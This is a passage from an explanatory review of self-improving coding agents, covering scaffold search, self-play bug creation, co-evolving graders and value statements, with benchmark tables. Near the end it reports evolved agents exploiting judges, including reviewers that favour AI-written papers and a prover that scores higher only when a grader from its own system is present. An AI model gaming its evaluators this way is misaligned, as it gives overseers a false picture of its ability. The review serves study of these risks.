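| Keep the child with the highest task score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Keep one child that a model picks without scores | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Build one change per round | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| No checks that the agent works (three runs) | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison, because both versions built seven children and kept one. The version that chose by task score solved five more tasks on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied the scores, but only one more on Verified and one fewer on Polyglot.

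The score-based version tested each child on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. If those were among the 60 in the final test, as seems likely, part of its lead comes from the winner's curse. It also required a lot of testing, with 210 task attempts in a full round.

### How much did the model already know?

If a model can improve a scaffold without seeing any task results, it must already contain some information about what makes a scaffold good. In one DeepSeek run, the researchers later tested the seven child agents from the first successful round. Six solved 76.7–83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 60.0% for the seed agent. The merged agent solved 81.7%. Four more updates added only 5 percentage points, or three tasks.

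Most of that run's gain therefore came from a single round of changes that the model proposed after reading the code. Some of the code's weaknesses were easy to spot, such as an editor that could only overwrite whole files and a shell tool that didn't report whether a command had succeeded.

Oddly, six different changes all helped by about the same amount. They may have fixed or avoided the same fault in different ways, or the seed agent's score of 60.0% may have been low by chance. The seventh child scored only 3.3%, so a change that sounds sensible can ruin an agent.

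A model's prior knowledge can also shape its proposals even when it has task logs to read. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, ran Claude Code on 30 SWE-bench Verified issues and asked it to propose scaffold changes after each session. Most of its 125 proposals referred to something that happened in the session. But 43 concerned linting (automatic checks for common coding errors and poor style), and 18 of those recommended a practice regardless of what had happened.

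DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own knowledge may explain most of ELITE's gain, but that knowledge depends partly on benchmarks. The model was probably trained on the code of many published scaffolds, and people developed some of those scaffolds by testing them on SWE-bench.

ELITE's results might also differ with a better seed agent, so the researchers tried mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold built by people, with Claude Opus 5.5. In a single run of ten rounds, the agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. In total it solved 128 of 160 tasks, up from 114. The improvement was more gradual than with the weaker seed agent, as the first accepted update gained only one SWE-bench Pro task.

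People still made many of the decisions. In the prompts, they asked for distinct improvements, forbade benchmark-specific changes and warned against adding repeated passes over a task. They also wrote the checks, without which the agents ended up worse than the seed agent. The researchers may also have used the benchmarks to choose seven children per round. Seven gave the best average score of the four numbers they tested, so if they chose it after seeing those results, the test tasks had some influence on the method.

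### Changing the tasks during the search

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different way to avoid a fixed task set by evolving the tasks along with the agent. The idea goes back to POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley. Clune also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

POET trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It made new courses by altering old ones, for example by adding wider gaps or taller stumps, and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moved walkers between courses, since skills from one course sometimes helped on another. Some of the courses it reached were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch.

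People still chose the types of obstacle and the formula that scored walking. That formula worked on every new course, so it was easy to create more courses. A system that invents programming tasks must also produce tests for each task that reliably distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, extend the Huxley-Gödel Machine by changing how the search judges its agents. An agent that writes mathematical proofs, for example, needs a grader. Their system evolves the grader as well as the prover:

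1. It divides the search into periods. During each one, the same grader marks every proof.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new graders and compares their marks with marks that people gave to a fixed set of proofs.
3. At the end of the period, the best new grader replaces the current one if it scores higher on that set.
4. The system then deletes the results that depended on the old grader, because scores from two different graders are not comparable.

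For programming, the system keeps the benchmark's tests and adds an evolving code reviewer. Its best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out DeepSWE tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search that used only the tests. Both ran on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. All the held-out scores for the two agents, including those at higher effort, are multiples of 1/28, so the test may have contained only 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks.

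Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks themselves, in an experiment closer to POET. As in HyperAgents, agents wrote reward functions for a walking robot, with jumping as the held-out task. After the first period, the search put progressively larger obstacles in the robot's path. All five searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. The average jumping score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. The result is promising, but a difference of two searches out of five could easily be due to chance.

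### Agents that write their own programming tasks

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model creates bugs and then repairs them. The method trains the model's parameters rather than its scaffold, but it still shows whether tasks a model makes for itself can teach skills that carry over to human-written tasks.

The model receives a software project without bug reports or instructions for running its tests. It works out how to run the tests, adds a bug to the code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. Scripts then check that the bug makes previously passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

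The same model then acts as the repairer. It is given the damaged project and the test changes that would expose the bug, and it succeeds if its repair passes the original tests. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug.

The model also earns a reward for creating bugs of suitable difficulty. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8s, for s between 0 and 1,

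and −0.8 if all attempts succeed or all fail. A bug that the model repairs 10% of the time earns 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.10. An invalid bug earns −1. In practice, rewarding difficulty was barely better than rewarding any valid bug, possibly because a few attempts give only a rough estimate of s.

Training on self-made tasks raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model did better than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests from the same projects. The skill also carried over to a different format, since the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-made tasks never did.

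Other systems hand over different parts of the process:

- *Socratic-SWE* (2026) has a coding agent write repair tasks aimed at its own weaknesses.
- *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026) evolves a scaffold that writes harder reasoning problems.
- *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has the system write and revise the programs that check its answers.

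| Source | What the system makes or changes | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Iacob and colleagues | Graders and reviewers | Task sets, examples for judging the graders, scoring code |
| Wei and colleagues | Bugs and the tests that expose them | Software projects, prompts, validity checks, final benchmarks |
| *Socratic-SWE* | Repair tasks and their tests | Trusted tasks that steer the task writer |
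| *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* | Problems and the scaffold that writes them | Verifier and rules for a valid problem; people also give input on scaffold changes |
| *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* | Checking programs and stored experience | The sequence of tasks and the final evaluation |

### The same task with different values

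People also influence a search through the instructions they give the agent. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, kept the tasks the same and varied a short statement of the agent's values.

The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5, improved a program for solving a given problem and could build tools to help, but it did not rewrite its own scaffold. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and the code from one session carried over to the next. The agent could see a development score as it worked, and a separate program measured the held-out score after the run.

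The four value statements came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They expressed openness (preferring bold changes), conservation (preferring small, proven changes), self-enhancement (beating records) and self-transcendence (being useful to others). One control group received a sentence saying that the agent had no values, and the other received an irrelevant text about weather and scenery.

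The researchers did ten runs for each statement on each of six problems. The table shows average held-out scores on two of them. One is a programming contest problem about drawing a fishing net around mackerel while avoiding sardines. The other is to pack circles into a square, and each extra point means the result is ten times closer to a reference record.

| Values | Fishing net | Circle packing |
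|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 4.85 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 4.43 |
| No values | 550,220 | 3.72 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 3.56 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 4.01 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 3.30 |

Across all six problems, an openness run beat a no-values run about 69% of the time, while a conservation run did so about 37%. Both differences were statistically significant. The programs also differed. On the fishing problem, every openness run ended with a more flexible search method, while every conservation run kept to a simpler one that works column by column.

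The effect did not hold on the game 2048, where openness was no better than having no values and the irrelevant text significantly lowered the score. That drop may be due to chance, since the study made 30 such comparisons of final scores and one or two would look significant even without any real differences.

The low scores for conservation are also less surprising given that its statement includes the advice "a solved problem is done: bank it and stop", which is a poor strategy when there are still sessions left to raise the score. The experiment therefore shows that a few lines of guidance can change the outcome, but not that openness is a better value in general.

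The agent's instruction file tells it to choose its own mission if people have not assigned one. It may then also set its own target, which it can make harder but not easier. Every reported run had an assigned problem, so the study does not show what an agent would choose to work on.

The researchers let agents rewrite their values on the fishing problem. The gap between the best and worst average scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size, as the average for openness fell to 557,242 and the average for conservation rose to 536,851. The rewritten statements were longer, and most became specific to the problem. Even general guidance can therefore drift towards the task when an agent is free to edit it.

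### Less dependence on a fixed set, more risk of drift

Self-made tasks can change as the agent improves, unlike a fixed subset. When Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs, it did worse than a model that kept creating new bugs. On DeepSWE, the search that used only the benchmark's tests stopped finding better agents, while the search with an evolving reviewer kept finding them.

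A system that makes its own tasks may drift towards those that are easy to produce. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to insert bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. These bugs were valid but taught the model less than the ones it made when told to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. The model still improved with all of these prompts.

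Tasks can also become skewed towards what is easy to verify. The same researchers left out written bug reports partly because a program cannot easily judge their quality. Their repairer saw the exact test changes instead, whereas real users often describe a problem vaguely. The model's gains still transferred to SWE-bench, but the self-made tasks gave it no practice at interpreting unclear requests.

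Another limit is that a model learns little from its own attempts at a task if they all fail. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a teacher model whose correct repairs could serve as examples for such tasks. The system beat self-play without a teacher by 2.6 and 4.1 points in the two main comparisons. Some useful tasks were therefore too hard for the student model to learn from alone.

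When a system also makes its own judges, the agents can learn to exploit the judges' biases. In Iacob and colleagues' work, a reviewer produced by the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, their system collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80% of the real accept-or-reject decisions.

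The proof-writing results show why outside judges matter. When the panel of three graders included one from the same system as the best evolved prover, that prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-built prover. Without that grader, the advantage disappeared, with the evolved prover averaging 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08.

Trusted human-made tasks can limit the drift. For each new task, *Socratic-SWE* estimates how training on it would change the model and compares that with the change from training on a set of trusted tasks. The task writer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in the same direction. This discourages useless tasks, but it also gives the trusted set a strong influence over what the model practises.
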